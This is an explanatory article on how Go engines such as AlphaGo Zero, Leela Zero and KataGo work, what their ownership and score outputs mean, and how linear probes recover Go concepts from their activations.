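# What Go-playing networks represent, and why they misjudge cyclic groups

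## Go and the networks that play it

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones do not move once placed, but the opponent can capture them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. For decades, computer programs played Go at amateur level. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

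AlphaGo and its successors, called engines, combine a neural network with a tree search. The network evaluates a position in one pass without looking ahead, while the search tries out continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. Programmers hand-coded little or none of the network's knowledge of Go, so researchers have looked inside it for the concepts that human players use. Researchers have also found that an opponent can lead the engines to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the engines that lose this way. Following the research on these concepts and this weakness requires some knowledge of Go and of how the networks work.

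### Groups, eyes, ladders and rings

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group, not counting diagonals, are its liberties. A single stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. When the opponent occupies a group's last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, and its owner has one move to save it, either by extending it to gain liberties or by capturing some of the stones around it.

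In the diagrams below, X is a black stone, O is a white stone, and a dot is an empty point. The top and left sides of the first diagram are edges of the board.

```
. X . X O
X X X X O
O O O O O
```

White surrounds Black's six stones but cannot capture them. The group has two liberties, the corner point and the point between the two upper stones. Each is an eye, an empty space that the group encloses. White would have to fill both eyes to capture the group. But a white stone played in either eye would have no liberties, and Black's group would still have one in the other eye, so the move is illegal under most rules and useless under the rest. If Black filled the eye between the upper stones, White could play in the corner, take the group's last liberty and capture all seven stones.

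Two eyes therefore make a group safe for good. Most groups in the middle of a game have no finished eyes, so players ask whether a group could still make two, or escape, with best play on both sides. Players call this question life and death. A dead group can stay on the board for a long time because neither player needs to use moves to remove it.

The game ends when both players pass. Under the rules on which the engines train, a player scores one point for each intersection their stones occupy or surround (the surrounded intersections are territory), and White receives komi, usually 7.5 extra points for moving second. In a situation called ko, two players can sometimes take back a single stone from each other without end, so the rules forbid repeating a position. This matters for the networks because whether a move is legal can depend on earlier moves as well as on the stones now on the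 board.

Liberties decide capturing races. Suppose a black group and a white group hem each other in, and neither has an eye or can escape. Each side fills the other's liberties, and the group that runs out first is captured. If they share no liberties and have three each, the side to move wins; with three against four, the side with four wins even if it moves second. Strong players count the moves needed to capture more than literal liberties. For example, a group with two liberties takes three moves to capture if the opponent has to make a connection before safely filling one of them. A network could hold a count that is useful for play but differs from the literal number of liberties.

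A ladder is a chase in which every move by the attacker puts the fleeing group back into atari:

```
. . . . . . .
. . X . . . .
. X O X . . .
. X O O X . .
. . X O a . .
. . . X . . .
. . . . . . .
```

White's four stones have one liberty, the point *a*. White plays there and now has two. Black plays directly to the right of *a*, leaving White with one again, the point below. The ladder continues in a staircase toward the lower right until it reaches the edge of the board, where White loses the whole group. If another white stone, called a ladder breaker, is on the path, the fleeing group can connect to it and escape, leaving Black with a broken wall of weak stones. A ladder breaker therefore decides whether the first move was good, and it can be on the far side of the board from where the ladder begins.

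The last shape is the cyclic group, which connects back to itself in a ring around other stones:

```
. . . . . . .
. X X X X X .
. X O O . X .
. X . O O X .
. X . . O X .
. X X X X X .
. . . . . . .
```

The black stones here form a closed ring, so a path along the lines from any stone to the next can go all the way around and return to the start from the other side. The group has 24 liberties, 20 outside the ring and four inside. Removing the black stone in the middle of the top row leaves the other 15 connected as one group but opens the ring, so the group is no longer cyclic. The rules of capture are the same for both shapes, and a person who counts liberties point by point has no special trouble with the ring.

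### From a position to a move

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, whose design most later engines adopted. Its input is 17 planes, each a 19 by 19 grid of zeros and ones. Eight planes mark the stones of the player to move, in the present position and the seven before it. Eight more do the same for the opponent's stones, and the last is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. The network needs the earlier positions to account for ko, and the colour to account for komi. The input does not mark groups, liberties or eyes.

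The planes first go through a convolutional layer. At each point of the board, the layer takes the numbers in the surrounding 3 by 3 square across all planes, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. A set of these weights is called a filter. Its outputs at all 361 points form a new grid, called a channel. AlphaGo Zero has 256 filters in each layer, and so 256 channels. A filter uses the same weights everywhere on the board, so it responds to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern occurs, as long as the pattern keeps its orientation. A rescaling step follows, and then a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

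After this first layer comes the long part of the network, 19 residual blocks in the smaller version and 39 in the larger. A block applies two convolutions to its input x, with a rectifier between them, and adds the result F(x) to what came in:

output = rectifier(x + F(x))

Each block thus computes a change to the existing channels. Information in a channel can pass through many blocks almost unchanged, which is one reason researchers can hope to follow a single channel through the network.

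Two small sets of layers, called heads, turn the final channels into outputs. The policy head reduces the 256 channels to two, then connects every number in them to each of 362 outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing. Normalising these outputs gives the probability of each move. The value head reduces the channels to one, passes it through a layer of 256 units and produces a single number between −1 and 1, where 1 means the player to move will win.

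The search grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. On each visit it descends the tree by choosing, in every position s, the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the move's probability from the policy head, N(s, a) counts earlier visits to the move, N(s) counts visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high P and few visits. As visits to a move accumulate, this term shrinks and Q has more influence. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search updates the averages along the path. After 1,600 visits, the engine chooses a move based on the visit counts.

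The same search supplies the training data. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and played against itself, storing for each position the search's distribution over moves, π, and the eventual winner, z (1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move). Training then adjusted the weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a value output v that differs from the game's result, the second penalises move probabilities p that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the next round of games. No term refers to liberties, eyes or ladders. If the network represents them, it is because they help to predict the search's move probabilities and the winner.

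Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that entered by other routes. The search contains the rules, so it removes captured stones and scores finished games without the network's help, and the training data include rotated and mirrored copies of each position. They report that from this start the engine learned about life and death, capturing races and territory, but came to ladders only much later in training. Ladders are among the first things a human beginner learns. They based this judgement on the games the engine played, and did not examine where the network represents any of these concepts.

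Search adds much of the engine's strength. The large network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, while the full engine reached 5,185. A gap of 200 points corresponds to winning 75% of games. The network alone was nearly as strong as the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144. A concept that seems to be missing from the network may still appear in the engine's play, because the search finds the answer by trying the moves.

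### How far information travels

A 3 by 3 convolution combines each point with its immediate neighbours, including diagonal ones, so it carries information one point in every direction. A residual block contains two such convolutions and carries information two points. AlphaGo Zero's first layer adds one more point, so information can travel 2n + 1 points after n blocks. Opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart, so information about one edge can affect the channels at the other only from the ninth block onward.

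A network of 20 or 40 blocks has more than enough depth to carry information across the board. But a computation may need more blocks than the straight-line distance requires. To count the liberties of a long winding group, the network may have to pass partial results from stone to stone, and that route can be much longer than the direct distance. The first blocks are the most limited in doing this, and each block has to handle every other group on the board with the same weights. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* identifies ladders and closed rings as the two long-range patterns that AlphaZero's architecture, the close successor of AlphaGo Zero's, handles badly on the full board. Distance alone cannot explain why, since most of the blocks in a large network come after information has crossed the board.

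*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo, David Wu's open-source engine, which has global pooling layers in two or three of its residual blocks. For each of a set of channels, a pooling layer computes the mean over the board, that mean scaled by the board's width, and the maximum. A further layer uses these numbers to compute an amount for each of the other channels, which it adds equally at every point. This makes information from anywhere on the board available everywhere in one step, but only as a summary. For example, a maximum can indicate that a feature is present but not where it is. Wu's main example of the layers' use is ko, where a threat in one corner can decide a fight in another. When he trained KataGo without the pooling layers in its blocks and in most of its policy head, it needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength.

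### The engines compared

The engines in the research literature share this general plan but differ in what their networks receive as input. The first AlphaGo had 48 input planes. Silver (2016) lists planes for the number of liberties each group has, the number a move would leave, the stones it would capture or lose, and whether it would succeed in capturing or escaping in a ladder. One plane excluded moves that fill the player's own eyes. DeepMind (2017) presented removing such hand-engineered features as one of the main changes in AlphaGo Zero.

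| Engine | Input to the network | Size | Training | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015 match version) | 48 planes, including liberties, captures and ladders; one more for the value network | Separate policy and value networks; 12 hidden layers of 192 filters in the policy network | 28.4 million positions from human games, then self-play | DeepMind did not release it |
| AlphaGo Zero | 17 planes: stones, seven earlier positions, side to move | 20 or 40 blocks of 256 channels, counting the first layer | Self-play: 4.9 million games in 3 days, or 29 million in 40 days | DeepMind did not release it |
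| ELF OpenGo | Compatible with Leela Zero's | 20 blocks of 256 channels | Self-play on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks | Public code and network |
| Leela Zero | 18 planes: stones, seven earlier positions, side to move | Up to 40 blocks of 256 channels | Several years of self-play on volunteers' computers, with some games from ELF's networks | Public code and networks; the project stopped in 2021 |
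| KataGo (2020 paper) | 18 planes, including liberties, ladders and safe areas; 10 numbers for rules, komi and passes | 20 blocks of 256 channels, with global pooling | Self-play for 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors | Public code and networks; training continues |

ELF OpenGo was Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, and its figures come from Wu, who compared KataGo with it. Leela Zero copies AlphaGo Zero almost exactly, but adds an input plane to fix a small flaw. Convolutions treat points beyond the edge of the board as zeros, so a colour plane reveals the edge only when it is full of ones, which gave one colour a slight advantage. Leela Zero has one plane for each colour, and one of the two is always full of ones. Its largest network has about 47 million weights.

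KataGo uses a similar number of planes, 18, but their content is quite different. Three mark the stones of groups with exactly one, two or three liberties. Three more mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, in the present position and in the two before it, and another marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. Two show pass-alive areas, which their owner would keep even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row. Ordinary program code computes all of these planes before the network runs. The remaining planes show the stones, the extent of the board, the last five moves and the points that ko forbids. KataGo also trains its network to produce additional outputs, such as a forecast of who will own each point.

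How to interpret a concept found inside a network depends on these inputs. If KataGo's middle layers represent that a group is in atari, the network may have copied this from its input, whereas the same finding in Leela Zero shows that the network learned to compute it from the stones. KataGo is still informative about concepts that its inputs leave out: liberty counts above three, eyes in groups whose safety is not yet certain, and territory in open positions. Leela Zero is much better for studying ladders, because KataGo's inputs already include the answer to the simple cases. None of the five engines has an input plane that marks rings.

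It is less clear how much the engines need the hand-made features. Silver tested AlphaGo's policy network on human games with parts of its input missing. With only four planes, which encoded the stones and a constant, it predicted 47.6% of the expert moves. Adding eight planes that show how recently each stone was played raised this to 54.7%. Adding eight more for liberties did not change this figure, but it raised the network's win rate against AlphaGo's full policy network from 30% to 38%. With all 48 planes, the network predicted 55.4% of the moves. It could apparently work out much of the liberty information, or predict human moves without it, but still played better when it had the counts. Similarly, Wu found that KataGo took about 1.55 times as long to train without the hand-made features and two minor adjustments to the end of the game.

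The public version of KataGo has changed considerably since 2020. Volunteers have continued its training in a public run that began in November 2020 and had collected over 106 million games by September 2026. In early 2023 the project adopted a design called a "nested residual bottleneck" structure in KataGo's release notes. Its blocks contain smaller blocks, so "18 blocks" in one of these networks is not comparable to 18 in an older one. A larger change came in the summer of 2026, when KataGo adopted transformers. According to the project's training site, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first official release to support them, and the main run received its first transformer networks in late August. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer, kata1-tf3-b11c768, whose name indicates 11 blocks of 768 channels. Training problems are probably still holding the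 transformers back, according to the site.

*Beyond the Board* explains that convolutional networks process nearby data, whereas a vision transformer, the transformer variant for images, processes the whole board at once. KataGo's newest networks are transformers, so they don't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, and the limit of two points per block does not apply to them. Findings about the internal workings of a convolutional KataGo therefore need to be tested again before they are extended to the current networks.

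### Probes, patches and two kinds of evidence

Linear probes are the most common tool for finding a concept in a network. The researcher runs the network on many positions and records the activations, which are the numbers its layers compute. A given layer of AlphaGo Zero has 256 activations for each point of the board. The researcher labels each point with the concept, such as whether the stone there is in atari, and fits a weight for each of the 256 numbers so that their weighted sum predicts the label. If the probe does well on new positions, the layer contains the concept in a form that a weighted sum can read out. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could compute liberties from the stones itself. The researcher also has to compare the results with those of a probe on the raw input, especially for KataGo.

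Activation patching intervenes in the network's computation. The researcher takes two positions that differ in one respect, say a ladder with a breaker and the same ladder without, and runs the network on both. The next step is to run it again on the position without the breaker while replacing some of its activations, perhaps one channel in one block, with those from the other position. A convenient measure of the effect is

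(patched output − output without breaker) / (output with breaker − output without breaker)

A result of 0 means the replacement did not change the output, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the value for the position with the breaker.

A successful probe provides correlational evidence. It shows that some activations vary with a concept, but the network may not use them, or the probe may have detected something that tends to accompany the concept, as large groups tend to have many liberties. Patching provides causal evidence because the researcher changes the activations, holds the rest of the input fixed and observes the output. However, patching can create a combination of activations that no real position would produce, and an effect in one set of ladders may be absent in ladders that run in another direction or start in a crowded corner.

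## What KataGo's ownership, score and future-move outputs show

Researchers need probes and patches because most Go networks output only move probabilities and a predicted winner. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, the final score and the opponent's next move. Users can display the ownership predictions as a coloured map of the board. If the map gives the points under a group of black stones to Black, the network seems to treat the group as alive, and users can see this without a probe. The reliability of this reading depends on how Wu trained the outputs and how KataGo's search processes them before a user sees them.

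### The extra targets and their losses

Wu trained KataGo to predict the winner and the search's move probabilities, as well as the final owner of every point, the final score difference, and the search's move probabilities for the opponent's next turn. Each prediction has its own term in the loss.

For ownership, let o be 1 if the player to move owns a point at the end of the game, 0 if the opponent does, and 0.5 if the players share it. Let ô be the network's prediction. On a board of width b, the loss is

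−(1.5 / b²) · Σ [o log ô + (1 − o) log(1 − ô)]

where the sum runs over all points. Dividing by b² turns the sum into an average, so a small board counts as much as a large one. KataGo reports the prediction on a scale from −1 to 1, on which a value v corresponds to a probability of (1 + v)/2. An ownership of +0.9 therefore means a 95% chance of owning the point, leaving aside points that the players share.

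The ownership head combines the values in the network's last channels at each point and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. It uses nothing from neighbouring points, so the residual blocks must already have gathered the information that affects the point's fate, such as an eye at the far end of the group. The head is close to a linear probe at the end of the network, except that the ownership loss also changed KataGo's blocks during training. Without that loss, KataGo might not have learned to forecast ownership, although *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes ownership-like activations in a network trained only to predict human moves.

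The score output gives a probability for each of 842 possible final margins, from −420.5 to +420.5 points. Two terms train it, each with a weight of 0.02. One is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual margin:

−0.02 · log p̂(actual margin)

This term ignores distance. If Black wins by 10.5 points, it doesn't matter to this term whether the network had expected 12.5 or 60.5. The other term compares cumulative probabilities, where C(x) is the probability of a margin below x:

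0.02 · Σ (C(x) − Ĉ(x))²

In the same example, if a network put all its probability on 12.5, its cumulative probability would be off by 1 at two margins, for a sum of 2. If it put all its probability on 60.5, the sum would be 50, because it would be off by 1 at 50 margins. Minimizing this sum pulls the forecast toward the actual margin even when the exact number is wrong.

For the opponent's reply, the policy head outputs a second set of move probabilities, π̂', which training compares with the search's distribution on the next turn, π':

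−0.15 · Σ π'(m) log π̂'(m)

The weight is low because KataGo never uses this output to choose a move. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu used a similar target in 2016 to improve the move predictions of Facebook's program Darkforest, which learned from existing games. Wu adopted it for self-play to make the network generalise better. He mostly guessed the weights of all these terms, aiming for them to influence training about 10% to 40% as much as the main policy and value terms.

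The ownership and score targets require finished games, so KataGo, unlike AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo, doesn't resign during self-play. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns in a row, KataGo searches less on each move and keeps fewer positions for training. So that the final board shows who owns each point, the players also have to capture dead stones before the end, unless the stones lie in an area that is already pass-alive for the other color.

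### What the targets add to training

Wu tested how much the targets helped by training without them. He ran several shorter trainings of about two days, each identical to the start of KataGo's main run except for one missing component. He then sampled networks from all the runs and rated them using about 147,000 games on the full board. He compared the runs by self-play evaluations instead of hours, and treated the computation for one evaluation as proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels.

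After the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations by the 20-block network, the main run had an Elo rating of 1,329. The run without ownership and score targets had a rating of 1,139 and needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Of the six components Wu tested, removing these targets had the largest effect, slightly larger than removing global pooling. The run without the opponent-reply target had a rating of 1,255 and needed about 1.30 times as much training. The reply target made little difference early on and more later, so a two-day run may be too short to show its full effect.

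Ownership still helped at the end of these runs, which is perhaps surprising because the networks were by then close to professional strength and must already have judged most positions well. Wu attributes this to the difficulty of credit assignment, which means working out which part of a position caused the result. Suppose the network predicts a win for Black, but Black loses because a group in one corner dies. The result alone doesn't show whether the network misjudged the corner, the centre or a group on the other side of the board, so training takes many games for the errors on unrelated parts of the board to average out.

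The ownership target gives the network a separate loss at each point on the board. If the network gave Black a 95% chance of owning a point and White owns it at the end, the loss there is −log 0.05, or about 3.0, before weighting, compared with −log 0.95, or about 0.05, where a 95% forecast was right. The largest corrections therefore start from the corner where the group died and go back through the activations that produced the forecast there. Wu suggests more generally that when an outcome is a sum or a logical combination of smaller events, training the network to predict those events is likely to help.

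The ablation fits this explanation but does not establish it. Wu removed the ownership and score targets together, although the score target does not locate errors on the board. A run with only the score target would have shown how much of the gain came from locating them. The hundreds of extra labels per position might also help simply because the winner is a single noisy label for a whole game. Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues had found some earlier evidence for such targets in 2018, when they used supervised learning to train their program CGI to predict ownership. CGI became better at predicting the results of human games and played slightly better.

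### What a user can see

According to its documentation, KataGo's analysis engine can report the ownership of each point in the current position and after each candidate move, along with the standard deviation of ownership across the positions in the search tree. It can also report the network's win rate and score from before any search, estimates of the short-term uncertainty in both, and a rough guess at how long the outcome will stay open. It has no field for the opponent's predicted reply, so the replies in a displayed variation come from the search. It also has no field for a future board position or for seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other without losing its own stones, so users have to infer a seki from the stones and the ownership map.

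KataGo reports two kinds of average score, which can differ considerably. The self-play score is the average final margin when KataGo plays both sides. The score lead is the number of points the leading player would have to give up, through komi for instance, to make the game even. The documentation's sample response gives one position a self-play score of 10.5 points and a lead of 8.2.

Wu explained the difference in a forum thread, *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*. In his example, a player can choose a safe move that leads to a loss by about 4 points, or a complicated move that occasionally wins but usually loses by a lot. An engine that plays to win takes the gamble and loses by an average of 20 points. Four extra points would make the safe line an even game, so for someone reviewing the game, the player is behind by 4. The older output also valued a pass on the first move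 of the game at −20 points, although passing should lose only about 14, which is twice KataGo's estimate of fair komi.

Wu therefore proposed training the network to predict the lead directly, which would make self-play several percent less efficient. According to a later post in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, he planned to keep the self-play score internally because the search maximises a combination of winning chances and that score. Even the lead can reflect a gamble if the search has already selected it for one of the next few moves.

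Like the self-play score, KataGo's ownership output is trained on how self-play games end. A trailing player's group can therefore have low ownership because KataGo would take risks with it, even if a cautious player could keep it alive. KataGo has no second ownership map that corrects for this.

### Reading life and death from ownership

Suppose a black group has 12 stones and surrounds three empty points. Under area scoring, all 15 points go to Black if the group lives and to White if it dies, so its fate changes the score by 30 points. Suppose also that White leads by 5 points on the rest of the board, including komi. If the group lives or dies as a whole and all 15 points have the same ownership value, the group contributes 15 times that value to Black's expected score.

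| Ownership | Chance the group lives | Expected points from the group | Black's expected final score | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 95% | +13.5 | +8.5 | Alive |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −5 | Unsettled |
| −0.9 | 5% | −13.5 | −18.5 | Dead |

In this simplified position, Black wins by 10 if the group lives and loses by 20 if it dies, so none of the expected scores can actually occur. With an ownership of 0, the group lives half the time, so Black wins half of the games but is 5 points behind on average. The score output can show both results, with one peak at +10 and another at −20, but the ownership map can't.

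The same sum over the whole board gives an estimate of the score. In *Predicted ownership heatmaps*, Wu (posting as lightvector) warned that this estimate may not be very good, because small errors at individual intersections don't always cancel. An error of 0.02 in the same direction at all 361 intersections adds up to 7.2 points, almost all of komi. This is one reason to train a separate score output.

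The forum posts also show that the map forecasts both future moves and the safety of stones already on the board. They contain maps from an early 15-block network for a corner with only one or two black stones in it. With a single black stone on the 3-4 point (counting lines from the two edges), the map marked a nearby empty point as White's, because White was likely to approach the corner there. With a stone on the 3-3 point, the likely white point was diagonally above it, where the network often played to press the stone from outside. In both cases the forecast depended on the openings the network tended to play at the time. A network that tended to play other openings could produce a different map of the same corner, even if its estimate of each stone's safety were the same.

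Go players define life and death by best play, but KataGo's ownership output predicts who will own each point at the end of a game played in KataGo's style. The prediction differs from a group's status under best play when KataGo gives up a group it could save in order to gain more elsewhere. It also differs when KataGo, playing both sides, makes the same mistake on each, since training then rewards the network for predicting the outcome of the mistake. The network can be wrong for other reasons in unfamiliar positions, and it makes confident errors on cyclic groups.

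An ownership near 0 is harder to interpret than a high or low one. Go players usually call a group unsettled when its fate depends on who plays there first. But the network's forecast accounts for whose turn it is, so if Black can save the group with one move, and no other move is worth as much, ownership should be high when Black is to play and low when White is. A value near 0 is more likely when the group's fate depends on a complicated fight or a ko, or when the player to move has an equally large move elsewhere. A better test for an unsettled group is to compare the ownership maps with Black to move and with White to move. KataGo's analysis engine allows this, since a user can enter a position as a set of stones and choose who plays first.

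At empty points, 0 can also mean that nothing important is at stake. A neutral point between two finished territories goes to whoever fills it last, and an empty point that both sides share in a seki stays empty. Training doesn't teach the network to distinguish such a point from an even fight. If the players are certain to share a point, its target is always 0.5. If each player owns it half the time, the target is 0 or 1 with an average of 0.5. In both cases, the best prediction is ô = 0.5 and the expected loss is log 2. Stones in a seki belong to their owners at the end, so a group can have an ownership near +1 without having two eyes. The ownership of a group's stones is therefore a better guide to its survival than the ownership of the empty points around it.

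The search also changes the ownership map. Suppose the network gives a group an ownership of +0.2 in the present position, and the search then finds a move that kills it. If 50 visits reach positions where the forecast is still +0.2 and 450 reach positions where it is −0.9, a plain average is −0.79. This average reflects the result of the search. To see the network's own forecast of +0.2, the user has to limit the analysis to one visit. The standard deviation across the search, 0.33 in this example, indicates that the evaluations differ. A deviation near zero doesn't distinguish a neutral point from an uncertain one whose fate the search never resolves, because the ownership of both can stay near 0 in every position of the tree.

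Even a correct forecast from the network alone doesn't show how the network computed it. The last channels might contain the result of counting eyes, or they might combine simpler signs, such as the size of the group, the nearby stones and the available space. The engine's move also may not depend on the forecast. A connection is plausible because the win and score outputs use summaries of the same 48 channels that the ownership head uses to make its map. But each output has its own weights, so a change in predicted ownership can accompany a change in the predicted winner without causing it. Researchers could test this by patching the activations, but not by looking at more maps.

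### Measuring tension with ownership maps

An ownership map also leaves out how the fates of different groups depend on each other. Suppose two black groups of 10 points each have an ownership of 0. If White can kill either group but not both, Black gains 10 points on one and loses 10 on the other, for a total of 0. If both groups live or die together, the total is +20 or −20. The ownership map is the same in both cases, but the players need to play differently.

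Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, tried to measure this kind of dependence by disturbing positions and recording how KataGo's ownership map changed. They treat the board as a network of nodes and links, in which every group of stones and every contested zone is a node. A contested zone is a connected area of at least two empty points whose ownership values lie between 0.05 and 0.75 in favor of either player. They split an area where its ownership values differ too much.

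For each position, the researchers obtained a map from a search of 100 visits. They then placed a stone for the player to move on a random empty point and obtained a new map from 10 visits, and repeated this with five random stones in all. For a group, Δ is the change in average ownership over its liberties. For a zone, it is the change over the zone's own points. The strength of the link between nodes i and j is

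w(i, j) = e^(−d/L) · |average of Δi · Δj| · √(Ei · Ej) / 19

Here d is the shortest distance between the nodes along the lines of the board. The length L is √(m/π), where m is the number of legal moves, so distant nodes count for less as the board fills up. With 300 legal moves L is about 9.8, and with 100 it is about 5.6. In a link between two groups, E is 1 divided by the group's number of liberties, so groups in danger have stronger links. In a link between a group and a zone, the group's E is its number of liberties, and the zone's E is the square of its number of points, divided by 19. Zones have no direct links to each other.

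The researchers define tension as the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. Two nodes joined by a link of strength w have a tension of w, and three nodes all linked to each other with strength w have a tension of 2w. Tension therefore grows with the strength of the links and with the number of nodes strongly linked to each other.

In the games Cerioli and colleagues analysed, tension rose through the opening, peaked in the middle of the game and fell as groups became settled. It was higher in professional games from 2016 to 2026 than in those from 2000 to 2015, and around the peak it was slightly higher still in Leela Zero's games. In a longer series of professional games, from 1980 to 2026, tension was stable until about 2007, then rose, and was highest between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the change to professionals learning from engines. The timing partly fits, but the rise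 began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The study also doesn't compare players who trained with engines to those who didn't, so other changes in professional play could have contributed.

High tension alone isn't a sign of strong play. Among amateurs, it was highest in beginners' games and fell steadily as rank rose, and it was higher in games of random moves than in professional games. The researchers had to add two other measures, the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones, to distinguish strong players' style from beginners' close fighting and the scattered moves of random games.

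Because ownership near 0 is ambiguous, the lower limit of 0.05 excludes the most evenly contested points as well as the neutral points it is meant to exclude, as the researchers acknowledge. They repeated the analysis with broader limits, including a lower limit of 0.01, and with narrower ones. The amount of tension changed, because links between groups and zones account for most of the measured tension, but it rose and fell over a game in much the same way. This pattern also held when they varied the number of visits and the number of random stones.

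A more serious problem is that two groups can respond to the same stone without depending on each other. A random stone often wastes a turn, which gives the opponent the next useful move. If Black wastes a turn while two separate black groups each need a move, the ownership of both may fall. The product of their changes is then positive, which creates a link because the formula doesn't first subtract each group's average change. The researchers found that tension followed a similar course over the game when they used the policy head's preferred move instead of a random stone. This suggests that wasted turns alone don't explain the result, but it doesn't show that a link between two particular groups reflects a real dependence.

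The researchers also checked KataGo's ownership maps against Leela Zero's play. Leela Zero has no ownership head, so they had it play out 50 positions from AlphaGo's games against professionals, 200 times each. They averaged the final ownership of each empty point and compared the result with KataGo's map from 20 visits. In most positions the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.98, with an average error between 0.15 and 0.35 on the scale from −1 to 1. Even where the maps differed most, the two engines broadly agreed on which groups were alive.

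KataGo's forecasts match the outcomes of another engine's games fairly well, at least in ordinary positions between strong players. The correlations leave out the points under stones, which would show most directly whether KataGo expects a group to die, so the evidence on life and death comes mainly from the researchers' visual comparison of the maps. Both engines also learned from self-play with similar networks and searches, so their maps could agree and still be wrong if both engines misjudge the same kind of group.

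## Linear probes for Go terms and board patterns

Wu trained KataGo's network to produce an ownership map, but nobody trained ELF OpenGo to output whether a group has an eye, so researchers need a probe to find out whether its network represents eyes. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) made an early attempt in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They collected human reviewers' comments on Go games and tested whether a linear probe could predict, from a network's activations, which Go terms a comment contained.

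### Labels from comments and from rules

The comments come from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer service that ran until 2016. Players submitted their games for review by a higher-rated player. Tomlin and colleagues collected 10,000 annotated games and focused on the 9,524 played on the full board. These contain 458,182 comments, each attached to a position, with a median length of 14 words.

The researchers used an online glossary to pick the 30 Go terms that appeared most often in the comments, such as "atari", "eye", "ko", "territory" and "alive". They labeled a position 1 for "atari" if its comment contained the word and 0 if it didn't. They added 60 control words that were not on the list of Go terms. Half were the most frequent words in the comments, such as "the" and "white". The other half, such as "question" and "hope", had roughly the same range of frequencies as the Go terms.

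Since a comment is an unreliable guide to what is on the board, the researchers also wrote rules to detect four patterns directly:

- A cut is a move that stops the opponent from connecting two separate groups on the next turn. The cutting stone's group must have at least two liberties.
- An eye is a connected empty area with stones of only one colour around it.
- A ladder move fills a group's only liberty and leaves the group with exactly two. The rule excludes trivial ladders along the edge.
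- A wall is a connected row or column of at least four stones of one colour.

These rules are cruder than players' use of the terms. The eye rule counts a large territory as a single eye and misses an eye that contains a dead enemy stone. The ladder rule marks moves that start or continue an escape but doesn't check for a ladder breaker. A probe could therefore detect ladder moves perfectly even if the network had no information about who wins the ladder.

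Tomlin and colleagues probed two networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached 1 kyu, a solid amateur rank, on a public server. Six of its seven input planes show the stones, sorted by colour and number of liberties, and the seventh is for ko. The other network, ELF OpenGo's, learned from self-play and receives recent positions but no liberty counts.

For each word or pattern, the researchers fitted a separate logistic regression to every layer, as well as to the raw input. If g is the list of activations, the probe's estimate of the probability that the label is 1 is

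p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · g + b)))

Fitting the probe changes only the weights w and the constant b, while the Go network stays fixed. The researchers used 10-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, fitted the probe on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing.

They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC). For "atari", this is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random position whose comment contains the word than to a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be misleading because the words are rare. Even a term that appears in 15,000 comments is missing from about 97% of all comments, so a probe that always answered "no" would be about 97% accurate.

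### What the probes recovered

The table gives the AUC at the best layer of each network for 12 of the 30 terms.

| Term in the comment | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that has approached a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Row of stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
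| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Alive | Safe from capture | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Territory | Controlled empty space | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Life | Safety from capture | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Up | Toward the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were statistically significantly more predictable than control words (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵). Across the 30 terms, the average AUC was 0.68 for the imitation network and 0.70 for ELF. The rule-based patterns were much easier to predict, with averages of 0.96 and 0.98. Ladders had the lowest scores of the four patterns in both networks, though ELF scored higher on them than the imitation network did. The researchers noticed that the imitation network often misplayed ladders, but they did not measure this.

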